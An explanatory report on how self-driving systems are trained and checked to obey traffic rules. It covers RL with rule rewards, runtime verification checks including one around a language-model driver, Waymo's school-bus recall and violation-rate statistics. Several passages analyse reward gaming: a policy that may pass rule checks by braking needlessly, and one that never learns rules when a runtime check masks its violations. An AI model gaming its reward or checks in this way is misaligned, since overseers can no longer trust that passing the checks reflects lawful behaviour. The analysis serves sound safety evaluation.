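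$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + 0.05\,\frac{m}{n} - \lVert a - a^{*}\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of rules that apply to the scene, $s_i$ is +1 if the action keeps rule $i$ and −1 if it breaks it, and $m$ is the number of rules kept. The last term penalises the squared difference between the model's action $a$ and the recorded action $a^{*}$.

The researchers compared three versions of the algorithm, called GRPO, GDPO and Dr. GRPO, on about 3,600 new images. After imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of the rule checks. With rule feedback, it passed between 97.3% and 97.6%, and Dr. GRPO did best. The average scores for each rule, from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always kept), show that the gains were very uneven:

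| Rule | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yielding | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Before the RL stage, the model never slowed down when it had to yield, but after training with Dr. GRPO it always did. Most of its speed violations had been on icy roads, where it complied only 43.6% of the time. Dagda and colleagues explain that the recorded driving did not always obey the rules either. All three versions raised compliance on ice to 100%, so rule feedback can correct a violation that a model has copied from recorded driving.

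The score for following distance barely improved, from 0.75 to 0.80. If each image counts as either +1 or −1, the model kept the rule in about 90% of images, up from 87%. The researchers suggest that this rule is harder because the right gap changes constantly with what the vehicle ahead does. During training, the rate of violations fluctuated between 8% and 16% without settling.

### Better driving, or just more braking?

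When the car was driving straight, the Dr. GRPO version braked in 38.7% of its actions and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two versions. This could mean that it had learned to be careful in the right places, but slowing down is also an easy way to pass all three checks. A slower car is less likely to exceed the speed threshold or follow too closely. The yielding check only requires the car to start slowing down, so a car that slows from 30 to 28 km/h and then drives over the crossing in front of a pedestrian could pass.

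The reward contained no term for progress, so only the imitation term discouraged needless braking. Suppose all three rules apply and the recorded driver used half throttle. A model that uses no throttle loses 0.25 points for imitation. If this turns one failed check into a pass, the model gains 0.68 points. Braking where every check already passes only loses points, so the reward doesn't favour braking everywhere. But a model that can't tell the two kinds of scene apart would benefit from braking in both. GRPO and GDPO also penalised the model for drifting from its imitation-trained version. Dr. GRPO had no such penalty, which may be why its model moved further towards braking.

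Dagda and colleagues also retrained the Dr. GRPO version, leaving one rule out of the reward each time. Yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the yielding rule, and to 5.4% without the speed rule, even though the reward still included yielding in the second case. They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers, which fits the results for following distance better than those for yielding. They don't state which images the percentages cover. If the percentages cover the images in which the car had to yield, then a model never rewarded for yielding still slowed down about 94% of the time. It could have learned this from the other two rules, which also reward slowing down.

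Another possible explanation is that the model got better at imitation. Its average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% during the RL stage, so before that stage it was imitating the recorded driver poorly. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the imitation term alone for the same length of time, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 92.9% to 97.6% came from the rules.

The scores also depend on the program that trained the driving model. A separate vision-language model identified the pedestrians, ice and crossings in each image, and training and testing used the same checks. If the vision-language model missed a pedestrian, the yielding rule did not apply to that image, so the driving model could not fail it. The test was also offline, meaning the driving model predicted actions for recorded images but never drove. An unnecessary stop therefore never made the car late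 or forced a van behind it to brake hard.

A better experiment would have the models drive complete routes in CARLA, in towns they had not trained on. CARLA records where every pedestrian is, so a separate program could evaluate the driving without relying on the vision-language model. The program should check whether the pedestrian got to cross first, and measure travel time and unnecessary stops. The comparison should include a model with extra imitation training but no rule feedback, and another with a reward for progress.

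The most informative scenes would come in pairs that differ in only one detail. For example, the same pedestrian could be waiting to cross at a zebra crossing in one scene and walking away from it in the other. A model that has learned to yield would slow down much more often for the waiting pedestrian and would let them cross. If it slows down equally often in both scenes, it has only learned to brake near pedestrians.

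## Can a separate check stop an unlawful manoeuvre before it happens?

A policy trained with rule feedback still breaks some rules. In the Highway Code experiment, even the best version failed more than 2% of its rule checks. Engineers can add a *runtime check*, a separate component that tests each planned manoeuvre while the car is driving and can replace it. Unlike an action mask, which limits the actions the policy can choose from, a runtime check receives a finished plan. It doesn't need access to the policy's parameters, so engineers can use it with either a trained or a hand-written planner.

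### One planning cycle

The best-developed example comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) presents a check that guarantees *legal safety*, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules.

Pek, Koschi and Althoff describe an earlier version of the check in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*. It sits between the planner and the software that steers and brakes, and it needs only the planned trajectory and the road users that the sensors have detected. They argue that a company could then change the planner at any time, or use a trained one, and would only have to certify the check.

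In each cycle, the planner first proposes a trajectory, usually a comfortable one based on what other road users will most likely do, such as the car ahead keeping its speed. The check then calculates every position each road user could lawfully reach, using a simple model with limits on speed and acceleration. The model rules out reversing and moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a driver does one of these anyway, the check stops ruling it out for that driver.

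The regions that other road users could reach grow quickly. A vehicle moving at 10 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 5 m/s² could be anywhere on a 5-metre stretch of road after one second, and anywhere on a 20-metre stretch after two. If the whole plan had to avoid these regions, the check would reject most plans in traffic.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how the check avoids this problem. It finds the last moment on the planned trajectory at which the car could still escape by braking or swerving, and attaches a fallback manoeuvre that starts at that moment. The fallback must avoid every position other road users could lawfully reach, and end in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

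If the check finds such a fallback, the car can start to follow the plan. Usually it never reaches the fallback, because a fraction of a second later the planner proposes a new trajectory and the check attaches a new fallback to it. If the check can't find a fallback for the new trajectory, the car continues with the last plan that passed, including the fallback at its end. The car therefore never has to search for a fallback during an emergency. The calculation takes less than 40 milliseconds.

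Pek and Althoff tested this in a BMW with a deliberately bad planner. It commanded random speeds, swung the car from side to side and ignored a foam dummy car standing in the lane. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s, and then the fallback stopped it directly in front of the dummy. The BMW stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments, but the scenes were simple and a vehicle that cut in front of it was simulated.

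### What does the proof cover?

The proof is by induction, like the one for the safe distance. The car starts at a standstill, and its first fallback is to stay there. In each later cycle, either the new plan passes and has a verified fallback, or it fails and the car still has the previous fallback. The car therefore always has a safe plan to follow, however bad the planner is. Hajieghrary and colleagues instead include the traffic rules as penalties in the planner's own calculation, and they state that their controller is not formally safe.

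The conclusion holds only if several assumptions are true. The sensors have to detect every relevant road user as soon as it comes into view, and measure its position and speed within known errors. Other people have to move within the limits set in the model. In the BMW tests, the model assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, a brisk walk, so the proof does not cover a child who runs into the road. The car also has to follow its trajectory closely enough, which it may fail to do on ice if the check assumes normal grip. Engineers can add a safety margin for such deviations, but they have to know how large the deviations can get.

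Even if all of this is true, the proof covers only collisions. The "legal" in "legal safety" mainly describes what other road users may do. A car that drives through a red light at an empty junction causes no accident, so it can break the law and still be legally safe in this sense.

The fallback may also be unlawful. When the simulated vehicle cut in front of the BMW and braked hard, the fallback took the BMW onto the shoulder. Drivers may not normally use the shoulder of a motorway, though most people would accept it in an emergency. A fallback that stops the car in its lane may block a junction. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design with two tests. The first checks that the planned trajectory is physically possible and obeys the traffic rules, and the second checks that the fallback avoids collisions in the worst case. Engineers would have to apply the first test to the fallback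 as well to ensure that it is lawful.

### A correct proof at a hidden stop sign

Suppose a branch hides a stop sign that isn't on the map. The planner proposes crossing the junction at 36 km/h. The sensors detect no other road users, so the calculation includes nobody who could reach the car's path, and the check finds a fallback. The plan passes, and the car drives past the stop sign without stopping.

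Adding a traffic rule to the check does not help here. The rule "if there is a stop sign ahead, stop at the line" is satisfied whenever the input contains no stop sign, just as the German drivers got a perfect score on a rule about traffic jams without being in one. The proof is valid, but only for the junction as it appears in the car's data.

The missing sign can also invalidate the collision proof. Suppose a cyclist who has priority is approaching on the other street. If the check includes right-of-way rules, the faulty map would make it treat the cyclist as having to give way, so its prediction would leave out the cyclist's path across the junction. Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision happens despite their check, the developers can show that someone else broke the traffic rules, but if the cyclist rode on and was hit, the car would have broken them.

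The tested version would have avoided this mistake because it didn't yet include right-of-way rules, so it would have allowed for the possibility that the cyclist might ride on. But the same caution also makes a car brake for people who would have given way.

### Braking for nothing

To find out how often their check would intervene, Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips through dense afternoon traffic near Munich. They ran the check on the recordings as if the driver's inputs had come from a planner. On the drive with the most interventions, the check ran 6,157 times and failed to verify the situation 101 times.

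The researchers checked these 101 cases by hand and found that 47 were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were needless. The missing right-of-way rules caused 33 of them. In another 14, the optimisation program failed to find a fallback, probably because of numerical errors. The remaining seven came from one vehicle that turned into a parking area outside the map, so the software treated it as able to drive anywhere.

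The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. That is a small disruption, but the human driver had priority on most of the route. A car that must constantly find gaps in traffic with priority would depend on right-of-way rules much more often. The recorded traffic also couldn't react to the braking. TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) reports that the check did not worsen the driving in simulations based on other Munich drives, but this is the university's own short account and includes no figures.

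Including right-of-way rules would probably remove most of the needless interventions, but the proof would then depend on the car detecting every sign, as the example with the cyclist shows. Engineers can choose between a check that brakes too often and one that relies on more of the car's data being right.

Needless braking can also be dangerous. When the car stays in its lane, the calculation leaves out the vehicles behind it, because the law requires their drivers to keep a safe distance. If the car brakes for nothing and a van hits it from behind, the proof still holds, since the van was too close. But German law also forbids drivers to brake hard without a good reason, so braking triggered by a false alarm can itself break the law.

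A gentler fallback takes longer to stop the car, so the check has to predict other road users' movements further ahead. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 1.7 seconds, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 3.5 seconds. With twice the time to move, other road users could reach much larger regions. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that a fallback that is too comfortable therefore makes the car overcautious, and uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise.

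If the check can't verify any new plan, the car stays where the fallback left it. It may block traffic until the situation changes or a remote operator gives it advice, which can also be wrong.

### Repairing the plan

A check can also change a plan instead of replacing it. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) tests the plans of Apollo, an open-source driving system, against Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic. If a plan's robustness, a measure of how far it is from breaking a law, falls below a threshold, the tool searches for a small change that raises it.

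In one example, a car is 44 metres from a stop line and the light is about to change. According to the plan, the car will be 8.15 metres from the line after six seconds and just past it after eight, when the light is red. The rule applies within two metres of the line, so the robustness at six seconds is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15, which is too low for a threshold of 10.

The tool now calculates how much the robustness would change if it slightly changed each quantity in the plan. Here the distance to the line has the largest effect, at 0.5 per metre, so the tool moves the planned position back by

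$$\frac{10 - 6.15}{0.5} = 7.7 \text{ metres}$$

The tool leaves the rest of the plan unchanged, so the car would now have to cover 16.6 metres in the last two seconds, nearly twice as far as it could at the planned speeds. The tool ignores such contradictions because it treats the planner as a black box. The control software follows the repaired plan as well as it can until the next plan arrives. Sun and colleagues prove that a repair always raises the robustness, but not that the increase is always enough to make the plan lawful.

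They tested the tool in simulation at three junctions, using scenes in which Apollo was known to break the traffic-light rules. The table shows in how many of 100 runs Apollo broke them.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 60 | 27 | 1 | 19 |
| Single direction | 82 | 74 | 5 | 76 |
| T-junction | 55 | 59 | 50 | 61 |

With a threshold of zero, the tool intervenes only when the plan already breaks the rule, which is sometimes too late. Thresholds of 1 or more also cause problems, because many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1. At these thresholds, the tool changed about half of all plans at the T-junction, compared with about 8% at a threshold of 0.7. The more cautious check therefore led to more violations at all three junctions.

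The results at the first two junctions show that a check can correct hesitation, but they are weak evidence that it can stop a car that is about to run a red light. The Chinese rule also covers green lights, and Apollo failed there because it stopped when it could have driven on. The tool made Apollo go, which shortened the average trip at the double-lined junction from 71 to 45 seconds. At the T-junction, Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command in the heavy traffic. This command overrides the planned trajectory, so the repair had no effect.

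The tool is fast enough for a real car, taking less than 2.5 milliseconds per plan on average. But it relies on accurate sensor data, so it would not have stopped the car at the hidden stop sign either.

### Does a policy learn to obey without the check?

A check can keep a policy from learning a rule. Suppose a policy trains by reinforcement learning with the check switched on and proposes to roll through a stop sign. The check stops the car, and the policy receives the same reward as if it had proposed to stop. Training therefore does not correct the proposal, and the car may roll through a stop sign if someone later removes the check or if the check misses the sign.

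The obvious remedy is to deduct a penalty $P$ whenever the check has to intervene. Suppose the check detects a violation with probability $p$, and the violation would bring a benefit $b$. The policy gets the benefit only if the check misses the violation, so proposing it pays if

$$(1-p)\,b > pP$$

With a penalty alone, a violation raised the expected reward when $b > pP$. If the benefit is 2 points and the check detects 90% of violations, the penalty has to be above 0.22 points when the check also stops the manoeuvre, compared with 2.2 when it doesn't. A smaller penalty also makes an untrained policy less likely to keep the car parked. But if the check detects only 10% of violations, stopping them barely helps, because the penalty still has to be above 18 points instead of 20.

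The ship experiments suggest that a policy should at least be trained with the check it will have later. But Krasowski and Althoff kept the mask on when they tested the policy that had trained with it, so their results don't show whether that policy had learned the rules.

Smirnova and colleagues came closer to an answer by putting explicit rules around their eight planners, such as braking hard before a stop line, without changing the planners themselves. With the rules, the planners obeyed the sign and reached the destination in 64.3 to 80.0% of scenes, up from 9% at most. A planner trained by RL did best, rising from 2.9% to 80.0%, and its collision rate fell from 21% to 13%. The simulator supplied the correct sign to the rules, so a real car with imperfect cameras would probably do worse.

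The researchers then trained their imitation planner on lawful drives produced by these restricted planners. After this training, it obeyed the sign in 96.6% of scenes without any rules around it, so a planner can learn lawful driving from restricted planners and keep it without the restrictions. Its joint score was 72.3%, higher than the 67.3% that the original version reached with the rules.

However, this planner learned by copying restricted drives, rather than by driving under the restrictions. Imitation pushed it to stop at the line, because any other path increased its error. It also learned from the best drives of eight different planners and received the signs as inputs, so the comparison between 72.3% and 67.3% isn't entirely fair. A direct test would train a driving policy by RL behind a check, with and without a penalty for interventions, and then count its violations with the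 check switched off. Until then, it seems sensible to train with the check on, penalise interventions and keep the check in the finished car.

### Checks around large driving models

A runtime check is especially attractive for large trained models, because engineers can't find a traffic rule in their parameters. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a check on a language model that makes driving decisions. The check calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach by carrying out a decision. It removes those that could lead to a collision or that break a traffic rule, such as keeping a safe distance, and always keeps a fallback ready.

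The software checks for collisions against everything the other road users could lawfully do, but it checks for traffic violations against only their most likely movements. The collision guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the traffic rules. If the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, the car with the language model should still be able to avoid a crash, but it may end up closer than the law allows.

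An end-to-end model, which turns camera images directly into a path, is harder to check because the check also requires the positions of lanes, signs and other road users. Waymo's model also outputs objects and road features. But if the layer that checks its paths gets the positions of stop signs from the same model, it will also miss any sign the model misses.

Engineers could give the check its own cameras and its own trained network, which would catch signs that only the main model misses. But if the car stopped whenever either network detected a sign, it would also stop for false detections by either one. The networks' mistakes would also not be independent, since a branch in front of a stop sign can hide it from both sets of cameras.

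## If the software is frozen before release, how do new violations appear?

Companies usually *freeze* a driving policy and the checks around it before release, so the code and parameters stay the same while the cars drive. A car that obeyed a rule in testing should therefore keep obeying it in the same situations. New violations can still appear when the roads change or when a situation comes up that was too rare to occur in testing. The next release can also introduce them, as happened in autumn 2025, when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses.

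### How a fleet learns

Suppose a driverless car rolls through a stop sign because a hedge half covers the sign. The car learns nothing from this by itself. It records the drive, and engineers pick out the scene, label what the car should have done and add it to the training data along with similar scenes. They train a new version of the driving software on the company's computers, test it and send it wirelessly to the cars. Every car then has the same new version, including cars that have never been near the hedge.

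Freezing the software prevents a car from picking up violations through *continuous learning*, in which it would keep adjusting its parameters as it drives. Suppose a car learned from the traffic around it and drove mostly in a district where hardly anyone stops fully at stop signs. It might be rolling through them within months, while an identical car across town still stopped. No engineer would have reviewed the change, and the original test results would no longer apply to the car.

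Before May 2021, a UN working group heard that regulators still had to deal with continuous learning in individual cars, as opposed to whole fleets, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulations. A later UN paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the maker must validate and assess again before installing it through a controlled update. Another UN paper in GlobalAutoRegs recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

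At a UN session in September 2022, the expert from OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects the vehicle's approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). This is a position on regulation and doesn't describe what each company does, but Waymo identifies its software by dated releases in its recall reports.

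The EU approves the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Authorities approve a *type* of system, so a car that retrained itself would gradually stop matching the type they had approved. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out how a maker can argue that a trained system poses no unreasonable risk. The standard also requires makers to monitor the system in operation and control wireless updates, according to the trade publication All About Industries.

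A new assessment is harder to carry out than to require. According to a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how makers develop AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explains that the new UN regulation on automated driving relies more on makers' safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

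In the United States, NHTSA does not approve self-driving systems in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Waymo could therefore install its August 2025 release without asking a regulator to review it.

### The release of 20 August 2025

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus) extended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why its cars stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on too early.

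The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, which is useful when a city bus is trying to pull out. The 20 August release changed a different part, the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

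Waymo's report doesn't describe the calculation, but a simplified example shows how updating one part of the software can make another part misbehave. Suppose the feature moves the car whenever the probability that a priority vehicle needs its space is above 0.5. The old method gives a stopped school bus a probability of 0.2, so the car waits. The new method is more accurate overall, so a test of the predictions alone would show an improvement. But it gives 0.6 to a bus that has been standing for twenty seconds, because most buses that have stood that long are about to leave. The car now moves, even though nobody has changed the feature or its threshold.

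It is unclear whether this counts as a learned violation, because the recall report doesn't specify whether training produced the new predictions. Even if it did, the training need not have included any recording or reward that favoured passing a school bus. The more basic fault was that the car put "get out of the way" above "stay stopped for the school bus", and Waymo's remedy was to stop it from doing so. A rulebook that ranked staying stopped higher would have kept the car waiting whatever it predicted, provided it recognised the bus's signals.

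Freezing the software kept it from changing after Waymo tested it, but it also put the same fault in every car. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

### From the first incident to the recall

Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm retracted. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case.

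An incident in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the one just described, drew more attention. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car approached a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. Since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already occurred.

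In October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. On 30 October, a company committee decided to install a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo rolled it out in steps between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, the company's safety board decided on a recall. By then every car had the new software, so the recall involved no further repair. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

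School districts counted more incidents than that. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the Austin school district sent to Waymo on 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported another six cases since May, so some of those probably predate the August release. A school district's report is not a citation, but the two districts' total of 25 is about twice the number Waymo attributed to this fault. The hotfix could therefore be expected to prevent only some of the violations.

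The Austin district also complained of five violations after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which had assured the district that updates were in place. The letter was premature, because the rollout took until 17 November. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, so the violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

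### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the rollout was complete, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, is still looking into the case. Its preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

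Shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service whose workers advise driverless cars from a distance. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the car waited, and one more followed it past the bus. These five presumably had human drivers, so a recording of the scene would be a poor example for imitation learning.

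In this case the car had stopped correctly, and a human mistake set it moving again. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered "No". The video may have been unclear, or the worker may have overlooked the stop arms. It is also unclear whether "No" meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

The car needed only one worker's answer to drive on. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 such questions a week about buses with active signals, and the workers answer 99% of them correctly. Ten cars a week would then drive past a bus. If a second worker had to confirm every "No" and the two made independent mistakes, this would fall to one car every ten weeks. But both workers would see the same video, so they would often make the same mistake.

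A safer design would not let a remote worker release the car while the car's sensors detect an extended stop arm. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily, for example when the software mistakes another sign for a stop arm. Nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) which criteria the car and its remote workers use to decide whether it may pass a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

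### Did the hotfix work?

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed in December 2025 that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. He gave no figures for school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, and the school district had counted about two dozen incidents by January.

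In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

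The fix may have worked even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so even a much lower rate of violations could have produced more of them after the fix. Some of the later incidents also had other causes, as the one on 12 January shows. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns. This suggests that the cars still had trouble recognising the signals, which changing their priorities would not solve.

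Waymo replied to the recall query that it had received no citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025, Austin alone recorded about 1.5 violations a week. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between March and the query, so the old rate would have produced about 30 violations. A fall from 30 to none would be hard to explain by chance.

However, a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it, and the cars may not have met school buses as often as before. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number and a count of every time a car passed a stopped bus, whether or not it was cited, the agency could calculate a failure rate for each release.

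### What could have caught the fault earlier?

A *regression test* checks whether a new release still does what the old one did correctly. Engineers run both versions through the same scenes and investigate any scene where the new one does worse. A test could have caught the school-bus fault only if its scene continued until the bus retracted its stop arm. The faulty release could have passed a test that ended as soon as the car stopped.

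The number of scenes matters too, because the fault appeared only in certain circumstances. Suppose it occurs in one of every 500 encounters with a stopped school bus. If the test scenes are a random sample of such encounters, the chance that $n$ of them all miss the fault is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^n$$

With 100 scenes, the chance of missing the fault is 82%, so the release would probably pass. The engineers would need about 1,500 scenes for a 95% chance of catching it. They would need far fewer if they knew where to look. For example, whenever someone changes the prediction method, they could test every feature that uses the predictions. For the school-bus feature, they would test scenes with long waits, buses about to leave and other priority vehicles behind the car.

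In a *staged rollout*, the company first installs the release on a few cars and compares them with the rest of the fleet. This can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but only if those faults happen often enough. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week across the fleet. If Waymo had installed the release on only 5% of its cars, it would have waited about 12 weeks on average for the first citation. A trial during the summer holidays would have been even less useful, because few school buses run then.

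The actual rollout seems to have had this weakness. The software was broadly installed nearly four weeks after its release date, and the first known incident came about a week later. Waymo could make a small trial more sensitive by automatically counting every car that moves off while a stop arm is out, even if no one issues a citation. Waymo did find the first incident through its own monitoring, without a citation, but most of the fleet apparently had the release by then.

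Once a company knows about a fault, it can *roll back* the software, which means reinstalling the previous release. Rollback can't prevent the first violation, but it can limit how many follow. Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August release, so rolling back should have removed it. The rollout ended 18 days after the decision of 30 October, enough time for about four citations at the average rate of 1.7 a week.

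The recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo considered a rollback. There may have been good reasons against it, since the older software would have lacked any safety improvements in the August release and may not have worked with newer maps or other components. NHTSA asked Waymo whether the parts affected by each relevant change since March 2020 were interchangeable with earlier versions.

If neither the new release nor the old one is good enough, the company can restrict where or when its cars drive. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stop operating when it knows that its software is breaking traffic rules. He points out that Waymo could also have put human safety drivers in its cars. Either measure would have worked even before anyone diagnosed the problem, and would have guarded against the remote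 worker's mistake as well as the software's.

Waymo defended itself by citing its overall safety record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. That record is a reason not to withdraw the whole fleet for months. It is a weaker reason for driving past schools at drop-off time with a known fault, because it doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses.

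Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a later case, in which cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Waymo didn't wait for a final repair, and every affected car had received an interim remedy by the time the company filed the report in May 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that makers should have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. For school buses, such a plan would have to specify in advance how many illegal passes would take the cars off the road during school hours, so that nobody has to negotiate the number while the violations continue.

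## How often do self-driving cars break traffic rules?

The public can often find out which traffic rules self-driving cars break but rarely how often they break them, because public records usually don't show how many times the cars faced a situation where the rule applied. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered. Without that number, twelve citations could mean that the cars passed one stopped bus in ten or one in a hundred thousand. Similar counts are usually missing for red lights, closed lanes and police officers' signals.

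### Counting the occasions

A car's violation rate for a rule should be the number of times it broke the rule divided by the number of times the rule applied. If a car meets 20 officers directing traffic by hand in 1,000 hours of driving and ignores five of them for ten seconds each, its violation rate is 25%. A program that divides by all driving time would instead find 50 seconds of violation in 3.6 million seconds and give the car a compliance score of 99.999%. This method makes a car look more compliant when the rule rarely applies. Rates per mile have the same weakness, because a company could halve them by adding a mile of empty road for every mile in town.

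Measuring how often a car breaks rules also requires deciding what counts as one occasion. A car that waits at a red light for 58 seconds and drives off two seconds before the light turns green has run it, even though the car complied for 97% of the time.

Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. As in the example of the school-bus fault, a car that breaks a rule with probability $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through $n$ encounters without a violation. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that remains is

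$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 encounters without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. A single violation would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%. To show that a car runs fewer than one red light in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 red lights without a violation.

If 4,000 cars each meet 100 red lights a day, the fleet will meet 30,000 in about two hours. But if each car meets an officer directing traffic once a month, the fleet needs more than seven months to record 30,000 such encounters, and by then the company may have replaced the software. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those the cars will meet later. Driving past the same stop sign 300 times reveals little about how the cars handle other stop signs.

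### Testing one sign at a time

In a simulator, researchers can make a rule apply in every scene. Smirnova and colleagues did this in September 2026 for 34 traffic signs from the Russian traffic code. At least 84% of the signs have an equivalent in each of the six other countries they checked. They sorted the signs into 29 types of scene and placed them on sections of real Moscow street maps. Each type had 20 test maps, and each map had ten variations of traffic, speed and starting position, for a total of 5,800 test scenes.

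The researchers designed the scenes to give the planner an incentive to break the rules. Any street prohibited by a sign is the shorter route to the destination. When the car has to give way, the simulator sends a line of vehicles along the main road just as the car arrives. On an ordinary drive, the main road might be empty, and a car that ignored the give-way sign would appear to obey it.

A planner passes a scene only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination. The table shows results for some of the planners by type of sign.

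| Planner | Reached the destination | Passed: priority | Passed: speed | Passed: obstacles | Passed: route | Passed: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula | 66.4% | 14.6% | 26.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (CaRL) | 73.7% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Imitation learning | 56.1% | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Imitation learning, retrained with signs | 74.8% | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
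| CaRL with hand-written sign rules | 81.3% | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

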